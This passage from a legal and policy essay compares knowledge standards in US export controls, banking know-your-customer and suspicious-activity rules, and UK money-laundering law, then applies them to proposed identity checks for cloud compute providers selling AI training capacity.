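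BIS defended the change in probability at length, but said little about the reasonable-person test except that it would help the public understand the definition. The safe harbour would have protected exporters from having knowledge imputed to them under that test, but not exporters who were actually aware. BIS thus assumed that some exporters would "know" things they were not aware of, which is impossible under the existing definition. BIS also kept the new definition out of the provision on criminal liability, which would have been unnecessary if nothing was changing.

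BIS's *Record of Comments* lists 18 responses, including letters from Boeing, Sun Microsystems and the Semiconductor Industry Association. David Kirby of CustomsPoint, who liked most of the proposal, wrote that people without a law degree would take "more likely than not" to mean 51 per cent or more, and "high probability" to mean perhaps 80 to 100 per cent. Another commenter, Bill Root, called the new test subjective and asked BIS to delete the word "objective", which suggests that the draft was not making the test clearer.

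The SBA Office of Advocacy (2004), which represents small businesses within the US government, made the legal case against BIS. It cited bankruptcy decisions in which courts had equated "more likely than not" with the ordinary civil standard of proof, and "high probability" with the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence. The analogy is imperfect because those standards concern how sure a court must be rather than an exporter, but the decisions show that American courts do not treat the two phrases as synonyms. The office predicted that small exporters would have to pay for more legal advice and staff training, and would face fines for conduct that had previously been lawful.

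BIS (2006) withdrew the proposal in October 2006. Commenters on the definition had most often said that the changes were substantive. Commenters also complained that BIS had not explained why any change was necessary, and asked it to revise or drop 12 of the red flags. Several predicted that few firms, if any, would use the safe harbour, and some thought a licence application would be simpler and probably faster. BIS said only that the proposal would neither clarify the public's responsibilities nor make the regulations more effective, and did not concede that the change was substantive. The existing definition, which required awareness, stayed in force.

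### Enforcement since 2024

BIS has since made more use of its existing definition. In guidance issued that July, BIS (2024) described how it warns firms about particular customers. It sends a "red flag" letter to inform a firm that one of its customers may have illegally passed on the same type of item that the firm had previously sold it. BIS treats the letter as giving the firm knowledge of a high probability that a violation may occur. Before shipping again, the firm should find positive evidence that the customer has stopped and record how it reached its decision. If the firm knowingly ships with the red flag unresolved, BIS will count that against it in any enforcement case. BIS can also send an "is informed" letter, which requires the recipient to get a licence for specified transactions, whatever it knows or believes about the customer.

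A red flag letter from BIS largely settles what the exporter had noticed. It resembles the notices that Sony sent to Cox, except that under the export regulations knowledge is enough for liability. But BIS's wording is looser than the regulations' definition of knowledge, because it refers to a high probability that a violation *may* occur rather than that it will. Even a customer that diverted one shipment may want the next for itself.

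On 15 August 2024 BIS (2024) imposed a $5.8 million penalty on TE Connectivity, a maker of electronic components. TE had made 79 shipments, worth $1.74 million, to Chinese organisations on the Entity List or for use in drones. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* accused it of acting with knowledge in 54 of them. A sales director in China had told his staff to refer to certain customers by number so that TE's compliance staff in the United States would not recognise them, and distributors had supplied misleading certificates about who would use the goods. BIS treated TE as having knowledge even though its own salespeople were deceiving it.

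BIS did not charge any of the other 25 shipments as knowing violations. It relied on the rule that shipments to the organisations involved need a licence whatever the exporter knows. Twenty-three went to the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, which researches hypersonic missiles. A Hong Kong distributor had falsified the paperwork, called the centre "Mianyang" and arranged for TE's account manager to meet its staff in nearby hotels. BIS alleged that TE "should have known" the truth anyway, because the centre's name appeared in reports that distributors sent to TE's sales staff. The remaining two shipments went to a university on the Entity List. The distributor had openly named the university, but TE's screening failed to match the spelling. TE had disclosed the shipments voluntarily, which may have encouraged leniency, but the choice of charges fits the definition, under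 which "should have known" is not knowledge.

BIS went further against Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes chip design tools. On 28 July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and to pay more than $140.6 million in criminal and civil penalties and forfeiture, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). BIS's own penalty was $95.3 million, and part of the criminal fine counted towards it.

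The case concerned a customer called Central South CAD Center. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* identifies it as an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university that had been on the Entity List since February 2015. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling and lending equipment, software and designs to the customer until September 2020, in 56 transactions worth about $45.3 million.

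The evidence of awareness came from across the company. The customer's registered address did not exist, but closely resembled one on the university's campus. In May 2015 an employee warned colleagues to be careful about what they called the customer because the subject was "too sensitive". When sales staff requested training invitations for the customer's employees, the subsidiary addressed the letters to the university's School of Computer. Technicians could see Cadence hardware on the campus, and one described the site as a "military based campus". A vice president told a colleague that the customer was the design arm of the maker of the TianHe supercomputer. When finance staff checked the customer's credit in 2020, they found almost nothing about it in English or Chinese. After they discussed this, Cadence exported another $15.6 million to the customer.

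Cadence had asked the customer for a letter of assurance in January 2019, but this did not protect it. Brent Carlson wrote on NYU's compliance blog that when there are red flags, such self-certification is more likely to increase a firm's risk than reduce it. He also noted that nobody alleged that Cadence's one-person export compliance team knew these facts. BIS instead combined what sales, technical, finance, legal and other staff knew. Carlson calls this the "collective knowledge" doctrine, which allows an inference that a company knew certain facts, but not that it intended to break the law.

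Combining employees' knowledge in this way is hard to reconcile with a test of awareness, because a company could then "know" something that nobody in it had realised. That problem hardly arose at Cadence, where some individual salespeople seem to have known all the relevant facts. According to Kharon, the court documents alleged that Cadence and its employees had "knowledge" of the alias. One employee had drafted a presentation explaining that US restrictions prevented Cadence from doing business with the university.

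The wording of the BIS order could matter more to other firms than the facts of the case. BIS accused Cadence of having "reason to know, including awareness of a high probability", which implies that reason to know is broader than awareness of a high probability. It also referred to "awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further due diligence". Such circumstances give a firm grounds for suspicion. Under the guidance, suspicion is a reason to inquire, but it does not yet meet the definition of knowledge. Cadence settled and admitted the conduct, so no court had to decide whether BIS had described the standard correctly. A firm facing weaker evidence would have good reason to contest BIS's description, and could point to the objective test that BIS proposed and then abandoned.

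BIS also applied General Prohibition Ten to what Cadence did after its lawyers discovered the connection. The lawyers stopped exports to the customer in September 2020, but Cadence then transferred the customer's software and designs to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that one employee called "the same customer". Cadence had reason to know that the original exports were illegal, so the transfer was a further violation.

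*$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, presents the Cadence settlement as a response to members of Congress who had complained in late 2024 that BIS was not using the full definition of knowledge. BIS reports about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. The Cadence penalty alone was more than a quarter of the 2025 total, so the increase is weak evidence of a general change in how BIS treats exporters.

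Smugglers of AI chips present a harder problem than Cadence's customer did. Michael Huneke's *Export Controls 'Loopholes' Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) cites reports of chip shipments labelled as tea or toys and of a fake company with its own website and email domain. Huneke argues that exporters cannot rely on forms that customers fill in themselves, and should concentrate their checks on the riskiest sales. But a convincing enough fake may raise no red flags, and the guidance then allows the exporter to believe what the customer says.

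## How banking law requires identity checks before any suspicion

A US bank has to collect certain facts about a new customer before it opens an account, however respectable the customer seems, whereas an exporter that sees no red flags can rely on what a new customer says. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking law, and the US cloud proposal of 2024 borrowed from it.

The Bank Secrecy Act is a group of US statutes, the oldest from 1970, that require banks to help the government trace criminal money. In 1992 Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, including a compliance officer, staff training and independent audits, according to the Federal Register's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 added customer identification requirements. The Financial Crimes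 Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, administers the Bank Secrecy Act. Banks now have separate duties to identify customers, find out who owns business customers, report suspicious transactions and obey sanctions, and each duty has its own standard of knowledge.

### Identity

Under *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a bank must obtain a customer's name, address and identification number, and an individual's date of birth, before opening an account. Americans give a taxpayer number, while foreigners can give a passport number instead. If a foreign business has no identification number, the bank must ask for other government documents certifying that the business exists.

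The bank must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time after the account opens. It can inspect a passport or a company's articles of incorporation. It can also compare the customer's answers with a public database or check references with other banks. If these checks don't establish a corporate customer's identity, the bank may have to look into the people who control the account.

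These procedures must enable the bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who each customer is. A bank can break this rule by knowing too little, whereas in copyright or export law an accuser tries to show that a firm knew too much to be innocent. The standard is partly subjective, since the bank must believe it knows the customer, and partly objective, since the belief must be reasonable, but it doesn't require certainty. Because the rule governs procedures, a bank that has none breaks it even if all its customers are honest. A bank that has procedures but is deceived by an excellent forgery has not necessarily broken it, since verification is required only as far as is "reasonable and practicable".

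The bank must also decide in advance what to do when it cannot form this belief, including when to refuse or close an account and when to report the customer. It must record how it resolved any substantive discrepancy in the customer's details and keep that record for five years.

In June 2025 three banking agencies, with FinCEN's agreement, relaxed one detail of the identity rules by letting banks get a customer's taxpayer number from a third party, partly because some people are unwilling to type the whole number into an online form. Mondaq's *FinCEN And Banking Agencies Allow Banks To Collect Customers' SSNs* notes that banks must still form a reasonable belief about the customer's identity.

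None of the required data covers what the customer wants the account for. Banks learn that through ongoing due diligence, a separate duty to understand each customer relationship, build a risk profile and monitor transactions.

### Ownership

Until May 2018, US banks did not have to know who owned their corporate customers. They now do under the eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, which FinCEN issued in 2016. A bank must identify each person who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 per cent of the company, and one person with significant responsibility for running it. If a company has five equal shareholders, none reaches the threshold, so the bank has to identify only the person responsible for running it. Many organisations that already answer to a regulator, such as banks and listed companies, are exempt.

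The bank can rely on what the customer says about its owners unless it knows of facts that would "reasonably call into question" whether the customer's answers are reliable. Like the red-flag test in *Viacom*, this rule requires actual knowledge of the facts but judges their meaning objectively. The bank does not have to look for contradictions, but if its own papers contradict the customer's statement, it cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody saw the significance.

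FinCEN distinguishes between verifying a person's identity and establishing that the person really owns the company, as the National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* explains, and the rule requires only the identity check. A criminal who lists a cousin as the owner and supplies the cousin's genuine passport may well pass.

In February 2026 FinCEN made part of banks' duty to identify a company's owners depend on what the bank knows. Banks previously had to identify the owners every time a company opened another account, even when nothing seemed wrong. *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) lets a bank do this only when the company opens its first account, when the bank later learns of facts that reasonably cast doubt on the ownership information, or when the bank's own risk-based procedures require it. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry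 group, had complained that repeat checks were extremely burdensome for banks whose customers open several accounts in a day. FinCEN accepted that repeat checks might produce some useful information but considered them increasingly inconsistent with a risk-based approach.

In November 2026, FinCEN proposed writing this relief into the regulation. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) gives a comment deadline of 19 January 2027 and confirms that the 2016 rule, as modified in February, still applies. The check at the first account is automatic under both versions.

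Sanneh (2026) points out in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* that the government has stopped requiring most American companies to report their owners to it. Banks must still ask companies who owns them, but they now have less official information to check the answers against.

### Suspicious transactions

The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to report a transaction of $5,000 or more if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that the customer arranged the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements. The bank must also report a transaction that seems to have no lawful purpose, or that is unusual for the customer, if it has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

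The list already includes "suspects", so "reason to suspect" would add nothing if it required actual suspicion. The natural reading is therefore objective, which makes the standard much easier to meet than the high-probability test for exporters. The bank also needs only a reason to suspect wrongdoing, which is less than a reason to believe it occurred.

The bank sends its report to FinCEN within 30 days of detecting the facts, or 60 if it needs time to identify a suspect. If the crime is still going on, it must also telephone the police or another law enforcement agency immediately. It may not tell the customer about the report. Regulators said in September 2026 that the bank can still discuss possible fraud with the customer as long as it keeps the report secret, according to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*. The law protects the bank from being sued for reporting.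 The reporting rule does not require the bank to block the payment or prove that anyone committed a crime.

### Sanctions

A bank that has identified a customer correctly can still break other laws by serving it. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance* states that an adequate identification programme will not by itself satisfy the reporting rules or the regulations of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury agency that administers economic sanctions.

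Civil liability under US sanctions is strict, so OFAC can fine a bank for a prohibited dealing with a sanctioned person even if the bank did not know who the person was and had no reason to know. The bank's knowledge can affect the size of the fine, and criminal punishment requires proof that the bank acted wilfully.

OFAC also applies sanctions to any company in which sanctioned people together own at least 50 per cent. If three of them own 20 per cent each, a bank could follow the ownership rule without identifying any of them as an owner and still be liable for moving the company's money. Strict liability therefore gives banks a reason to ask for more than the ownership rule requires, much as the "should have known" standard does in the Justice Department's data-security rule.

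### Britain's negligence test

British law applies an objective reporting standard to individual employees. Under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, people in the regulated sector, which includes banking, commit an offence if they know or suspect that someone is laundering money, or have "reasonable grounds for knowing or suspecting" it, and fail to report it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

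The official explanatory notes to the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* (2002) call this a "negligence test" and justify it by saying that people in the regulated sector should be more diligent than those in other businesses. The Act softens the test. An employee who did not know or suspect anything has a defence if the employer failed to provide the required training. Courts must also consider Treasury-approved guidance, which gives bank staff some idea of what a reasonable person in their job would find suspicious. Bankers have had industry guidance on money laundering since 1990.

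Prosecutions were rare in the Act's first two decades. But Kingsley Napley (2021), a London law firm, reported that prosecutors had issued guidance allowing a charge even when they could not show that anyone had laundered money or planned to. On that view, an employee could go to prison for not reporting money laundering that he never suspected and that nobody can prove.

The best authority on this point is *R v Sally Lane and John Letts*, the terrorist-funding case, in which the UK Supreme Court held that such wording does not require actual suspicion. The court ruled before the trial, when nobody had heard evidence about the money the two defendants were accused of sending overseas, and decided only what the prosecution would need to prove.

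The defendants relied on the presumption that a crime requires a guilty mind. They argued that "has reasonable cause to suspect" was ambiguous, and that the court should choose the meaning that favoured the accused, especially for an offence this serious. They cited *R v Saik*, in which the House of Lords had read similar words in a money-laundering statute as requiring actual suspicion.

Lord Hughes, writing for a unanimous court, answered that the presumption helps judges interpret a statute that is silent or unclear about the state of mind required. It does not allow them to replace the offence Parliament wrote with one they would have preferred. Parliament had reworded this offence in 1989 to remove the need for actual suspicion, and the court had to respect that. *Saik* did not help the defendants because the offence there required the defendant to act for the purpose of helping a criminal,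 and Saik had also admitted that he was suspicious.

The defendants also feared that an objective test would amount to strict liability. Lord Hughes disagreed because the test still depends on what information the accused had. Someone who has the facts but fails to draw the obvious conclusion is still culpable, though less so than someone who knows the truth, and a judge can reflect that difference in the sentence.

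The reasoning in *Lane and Letts* extends to section 330, although the case did not concern that section. Lord Hughes discussed a reporting offence in the Terrorism Act that uses almost the same words as section 330. He thought it "plain beyond argument" that reasonable grounds for suspicion could not mean actual suspicion in that section or any other with the same structure, which includes section 330.

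Neither the funding offence nor section 330 applies the full "should have known" standard. Under section 330, the information that provides the grounds for suspicion must have reached the employee in the course of business, so an employee does not commit the offence by failing to discover something that could only have been found by investigating further.

### From the customer's file to a reason to suspect

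That limit protects a bank less than it protects most people, because other rules already require the bank to collect so much information.

Suppose the three-week-old company from the earlier example applies for a US bank account. This time it has to name its owners, and it lists a 20-year-old student as sole owner and manager. It says it tests software and expects to receive about $20,000 a month. In its second month it receives $600,000 from 40 individuals and sends almost all of it abroad within a day, and no one at the bank notices.

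The payments alone might be those of a busy online shop. But the bank also holds the registration papers, the student's date of birth and the description of the business from its due diligence. A regulator can compare these records with the payments and argue that the bank had reason to suspect the company. On an objective reading of the rule, the regulator would not need to show that any employee had made the connection. BIS had a harder task in the Cadence case, where the export rules required awareness and it had to combine what employees in several departments knew.

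The bank would not have been safer if it had collected no information, because failing to collect it is itself a violation. This is the main advantage of combining a duty to collect with an objective standard. Under the copyright safe harbour, a host that never looks at its videos faces less legal risk than one that does. But a bank that doesn't collect the information breaks the identification rule, and one that collects it but ignores what it finds may break the reporting rule.

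The combination works only for information that the bank has to collect. When a question is optional, the bank still has some reason not to ask it, because the answer may later count against the bank. The February 2026 relief slightly expanded what is optional. A bank that uses the relief and does not ask about ownership again at a second account may not learn something that would have forced it to investigate.

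Lawmakers can also prevent the information that companies collect from creating liability. A British bill of September 2022, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Money laundering* (2022), contained an exception to section 330 for information that came only from certain checks on a customer's immigration status. The exception applied only if the employee would have had no reasonable grounds for knowledge or suspicion without that information. The drafters evidently expected that staff could otherwise be prosecuted over information from a check made for an unrelated purpose. An AI company that collected identity documents to comply with export controls might want similar protection against a negligence claim by the victims of a customer's cyberattack.

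### What would carry over to AI sales

Compute providers could copy the identification and ownership rules fairly easily. They can ask for a company's registration papers and the names of its owners, and keep the same records, just as a bank can. The rules would have the same weaknesses, including that a cousin with a genuine passport could stand in for the real owner.

A US bank can rely on another institution's identity checks if doing so is reasonable, a federal regulator supervises that institution, and a contract requires the institution to certify each year that it has carried out its anti-money-laundering programme and will perform the checks. These conditions are harder to meet with AI resellers because most have no such regulator, so a provider that relied on a reseller's checks would have little besides the contract.

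In June 2026, regulators proposed requiring companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar, to identify the customers they deal with directly, but not everyone who later holds a token. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN and Banking Agencies Propose Customer Identification Program Rule for Stablecoin Issuers*, the regulators thought identifying every user would be nearly impossible. A similar rule for model providers would require them to identify a software company that builds a product on their model, but not the people who use that product. It would also miss the three-week-old company in the original example, which bought its access through a reseller, unless the reseller had its own duty to check.

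The reporting rule would be much harder to transfer, because it relies on institutions that AI sellers mostly lack. Government examiners inspect banks and can find a missing procedure before it causes harm. Without examiners, a duty to keep good files is hard to enforce, because an incomplete file usually leaves no victim to complain. Even in banking, the extent of this supervision is disputed. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed that once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. Haque (2026) reported in October, in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, that the proposal had started a debate about whether supervision would become smarter or merely weaker.

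Banks also have a better idea than AI providers of what is normal. A bank can compare a payment with the customer's past payments and with those of thousands of similar businesses, and most companies' finances follow familiar patterns of wages, rent and sales. AI use has a much shorter history, and what customers do changes whenever a more capable model comes out. A sudden tenfold increase in use might mean that a customer has started attacking networks or launched a successful product. A model provider may be able to find out which by reading the customer's requests, which contain far more information than a payment does. A compute provider that sees only how many chips a customer is using cannot do this.

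The most important difference between banks and AI companies may be what they can do with a weak suspicion. A bank that has doubts about a payment can send FinCEN a confidential report, with legal protection, and often keep the customer. FinCEN can compare the report with those from other banks, which may have seen other parts of the same scheme. A threshold as low as "reason to suspect" is reasonable under this system, since an innocent customer may suffer nothing worse than an entry in a government database. AI companies have no general equivalent of FinCEN. If a law held them to the same threshold without creating one, a provider with mild doubts about a security researcher would have to either cut off the account or risk liability for keeping it open.

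## Identity checks proposed for cloud computing providers

The first detailed plans to bring banking-style checks into AI concerned compute providers. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which many developers rent from a few large companies. Renting also left a gap in US export controls, because a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could still rent time on one. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity because the provider ships nothing to the user.

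### Full checks for the largest customers

Microsoft had already called for know-your-customer checks on AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) described how they might work. It proposed checking only the biggest customers, whether American or foreign. Providers would run full checks on any customer whose total computing use was going to reach a set threshold, counted in floating-point operations (the individual calculations that chips perform). The suggested starting threshold was roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models had needed that much computing. The government would review the threshold regularly, partly because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing.

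Providers could apply this threshold without reading anyone's data, because they already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and a cut-off for any customer that reached it without completing the checks. They expected few borderline cases. Most customers use far less computing than the threshold, the developers of leading models use far more, and orders that large usually involve negotiations with a sales team.

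The proposed checks resemble a bank's. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, a list of directors and senior managers, and the personal details of every beneficial owner, and compare them with government registers. It would also ask in general terms what the customer wanted the computing for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. Afterwards it would watch for usage that did not match the stated purpose, for example if a customer that said it was running a finished model seemed to be training a new one.

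Under this scheme, a provider would report customers that match a "high-risk" profile written by the government, whereas a bank has to report what it has reason to suspect. The suggested warning signs include being on the Entity List, strong links to a country of concern, an unclear source of funding, and a request for far more computing than today's best models need. Providers would not have to decide for themselves what looks suspicious, but a customer can hide its links to a foreign government, so the law would still have to settle how hard the provider must look for them.

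Egan and Heim expected evasion, since an AI developer could divide a project among several providers, just as bank customers split large cash deposits to stay below the reporting threshold. Providers could detect this by sharing information, but antitrust law might restrict what competitors can share. Egan and Heim also warned that rules may achieve little without enforcement. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements for more than a decade, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports.

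They proposed combining their scheme with an existing presidential order on cloud computing, so that all customers would get a light check and the largest a thorough one. The government did propose a rule with two levels, but their requirements differed from those in this proposal.

### The Commerce proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) rested on two executive orders. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to counter foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can obtain records. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, of 30 October 2023, extended the checks to customers of foreign resellers. It also called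 for reports when foreigners trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

Commerce drew heavily on banking rules for its proposed identity checks. Each provider would need a written customer identification programme that let it form a "reasonable belief" about who each foreign customer was. Before opening an account, it would have to obtain the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would also need the names of beneficial owners, defined much as in banking law. Commerce left out national identification numbers because public comments had convinced it that verifying them would be unduly burdensome.

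Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the Commerce proposal had no minimum size and covered even free trials. It exempted American customers with American owners, but in practice providers would have had to question everyone to find out who was exempt. A foreign hacker could also have exploited the exemption by finding an American to open the account, so Commerce proposed requiring "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American.

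Under this rule, the three-week-old company from the earlier example would have had to disclose its owners to rent chips, but the provider would not have had to ask what the chips were for. The rule would probably not have applied to the company's actual purchase, which was access to a model, because it covered only services that let customers run software of their choice.

The proposed rule would have made providers responsible for their foreign resellers. A provider could do business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller had its own identification programme, and the provider would have to give Commerce a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. If evidence showed that the reseller was neglecting its programme, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have 30 days to end the relationship once it had "knowledge" that the reseller had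 not fixed the problem. Most AI resellers have no regulator, unlike the institutions on which banks rely, and the proposal would have partly addressed this by giving providers some of a regulator's work.

Every year the provider would certify to Commerce that it had reviewed its programme, updated it for new threats, counted the customers it could not verify and recorded what it did about each one. Commerce could inspect the programmes, carry out its own assessments and request audits, which would have given it some of the powers of bank examiners.

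A provider could be exempt from the identity rules, and monitor customers' behaviour instead, if it ran an approved programme to deter abuse. It would have to identify red flags, look for them in customers' accounts and respond to any it found, for example by suspending the account. Commerce would also consider whether the provider shared threat information with others and helped the police. The exemption would not cover reports on model training.

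### Knowledge of a training run

A provider had to verify a foreign customer's identity regardless of what it knew or suspected, but it had to report model training only when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that "results or could result" in a foreign person training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and its owners, estimate the number of operations, give the expected start and end dates, and describe how the developer protected the finished model from theft.

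Commerce took its definition of knowledge from the export regulations, so "an awareness of a high probability" counted as knowledge, and officials could infer that awareness from wilful avoidance of facts. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* therefore mentions wilful blindness in its summary of the trigger.

The word "could" makes this standard much easier to meet than the one for exporters. On a literal reading, a provider meets it by realising that the deal makes it possible for a customer to train such a model, even if the provider doesn't think this is likely. Anyone who rents out enough chips for the job realises that. Commerce's examples suggest a narrower standard. In one, an American company invests in a foreign firm partly by giving it computing credits, and has reason to believe that the firm intends to use them to train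 a large model. In another, an American company agrees to train a model below the technical threshold for a foreign customer, but has to report it after changes during training give the company reason to believe that the model will qualify. The details about what each company has reason to believe would be unnecessary if a mere possibility were enough.

Other passages point towards a stricter rule. In the preamble, Commerce wrote that a provider would commit a violation by failing to report a transaction that it "knows or should know" about. This is a constructive knowledge standard, which the export definition does not include. The deadline clause gave the provider 15 days from the transaction "occurring" or from having knowledge of it, and the first trigger requires no knowledge. Courts generally give a regulation's text more weight than its preamble, so a provider would have had a good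 argument that it was responsible only for what it was aware of. Commerce would still have needed to fix the contradiction in a final rule. Commerce also asked the public which red flags, if any, should create a presumption that a customer was training a covered model. Such a presumption would have spared officials from proving awareness.

Suppose two providers each rent a foreign developer enough chips to train a covered model. The first never asks who the developer is, so it breaks the identity rule when it opens the account. The second verifies the developer's identity but never asks about its plans, so on the narrower reading it may have nothing to report, because it is not aware of any training. Commerce reduced this incentive not to ask by requiring providers to describe in their annual filings how they detected large training runs. But it set no minimum standard for the methods, and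 it would have exempted providers with an approved abuse programme from those filings.

Commerce also postponed setting the technical threshold. Until Commerce set one, Biden's order used 10^26 operations, together with conditions on the computing cluster. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, recommended that the final rule use an adjustable compute threshold. This would have made knowledge easier to prove, because a provider knows how much computing it has sold but often can't judge what a model will be able to do.

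### Objections and Commerce's answers

ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, supports the aim of stopping foreign hackers but argues that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Other critics had told Commerce earlier that malicious actors were savvy enough to avoid identity verification. Commerce's statement of purpose partly answers these objections, since one aim of the records was to help law enforcement after an attack. A hacker who uses a stolen passport still leaves payment details and internet addresses, though a careful one can disguise those too.

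A second group of companies argued that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. CSET argued that security also required US allies to adopt similar rules, because non-US providers were outside BIS's jurisdiction. Commerce had widened this gap by excluding the foreign subsidiaries of American providers at the industry's request. It told those who wanted no rule that both presidents had ordered it to propose one.

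Commerce estimated that compliance would cost the whole industry between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because Commerce did not know how many resellers there were. The low figure assumes 25 affected companies, and the high figure adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably do not sell cloud computing. Commerce also assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 covered accounts a year and spend 20 minutes checking each one. Those numbers look far too low for the four large providers that dominate the market. Commerce could not estimate the benefits in dollars, and pointed instead to the high cost of cyberattacks. It refused to exempt small companies because hackers could then rent from them.

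Commenters objected on privacy grounds that providers would build up large files on their customers, including when and from where each foreign customer used its account. They also worried about conflicts with European and Californian data-protection law. Commerce responded that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, which is a weak answer for a rule that would have applied to customers worldwide. It proposed more concrete safeguards for the records, requiring providers to protect them, for example by encryption, and to keep them from employees who did not need them. Providers could have deleted the records two years after the customer closed the account or stopped using it.

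### What became of the proposal

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. Akin Gump expected a final rule to follow, but none appears to have been issued. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. American cloud providers do not have to run these checks, because a proposed rule is not binding.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the instructions behind the proposal's reports on model training and its specific duties concerning foreign resellers, but did not formally withdraw the proposal. The plan to identify foreign customers came from Trump's 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect. Commerce could therefore still finish the identity requirements, but would need a new legal basis for the requirements about how customers use the computing. BIS has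 since addressed customers' use through the export regulations, in a November 2026 rule on remote computing. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), that rule uses the same definition of knowledge.

### California's question about purpose

California's legislature went further on intended use in SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of very large AI models. The bill's main duties fell on developers, but one section covered anyone operating a large computing cluster, which had to have a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that theoretical speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. A model trained with more operations than that, at a cost of more than $100 million, was a "covered model" under the bill.

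The section applied when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The operator needed written procedures for obtaining the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and for assessing whether the customer intended to train such a model. Each time the customer returned to use a similar amount of computing, the operator had to validate the earlier information and repeat the assessment. It also had to keep records for seven years, show them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

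Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. The cluster section is still a useful comparison because it would have required operators to assess a customer's intentions even if nothing looked suspicious. An operator that never asked could not have used ignorance as a defence. But the duty was to have a procedure for assessing intent, not to guarantee that the assessment was right, so an honest operator would not have been in breach if a customer lied convincingly.

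| | Egan and Heim | Commerce proposal | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | American and foreign | Foreign, or with foreign owners | American and foreign |
| Size threshold for checks | About the computing used for GPT-4 | None | Enough to train a covered model |
| Beneficial owners | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |
| Purpose | General description, compared with later use | Not asked | Business purpose, and an assessment of intent to train |
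| Information for the government | Reports on customers matching a high-risk profile | Annual certification; reports on known training runs | Records on request |

### What a compute provider can see

What the provider can observe limits any duty concerning intended use. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers already have most of the information they would need to keep records for regulators and verify some of what customers do. Providers know who pays and have basic technical data about how each customer uses the hardware. From this they could probably work out how much computing a job has used and whether it involves training a model or running one. Egan and Heim add that the number of chips and how they are connected tend to differ by purpose, and that customers usually specify both when they order.

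Cloud providers usually do not see the content of their customers' work. Contracts commonly forbid them to look at it, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which is designed to make looking technically impossible. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot currently verify what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They hope customers will eventually be able to prove such things without revealing anything else.

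Even the signs that a cloud provider can see can be misleading. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, so Egan and Heim estimate that a customer may use two to four times as much computing as that run needs. A customer could also try to disguise a training run as other work, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to such deception among the unsolved problems.

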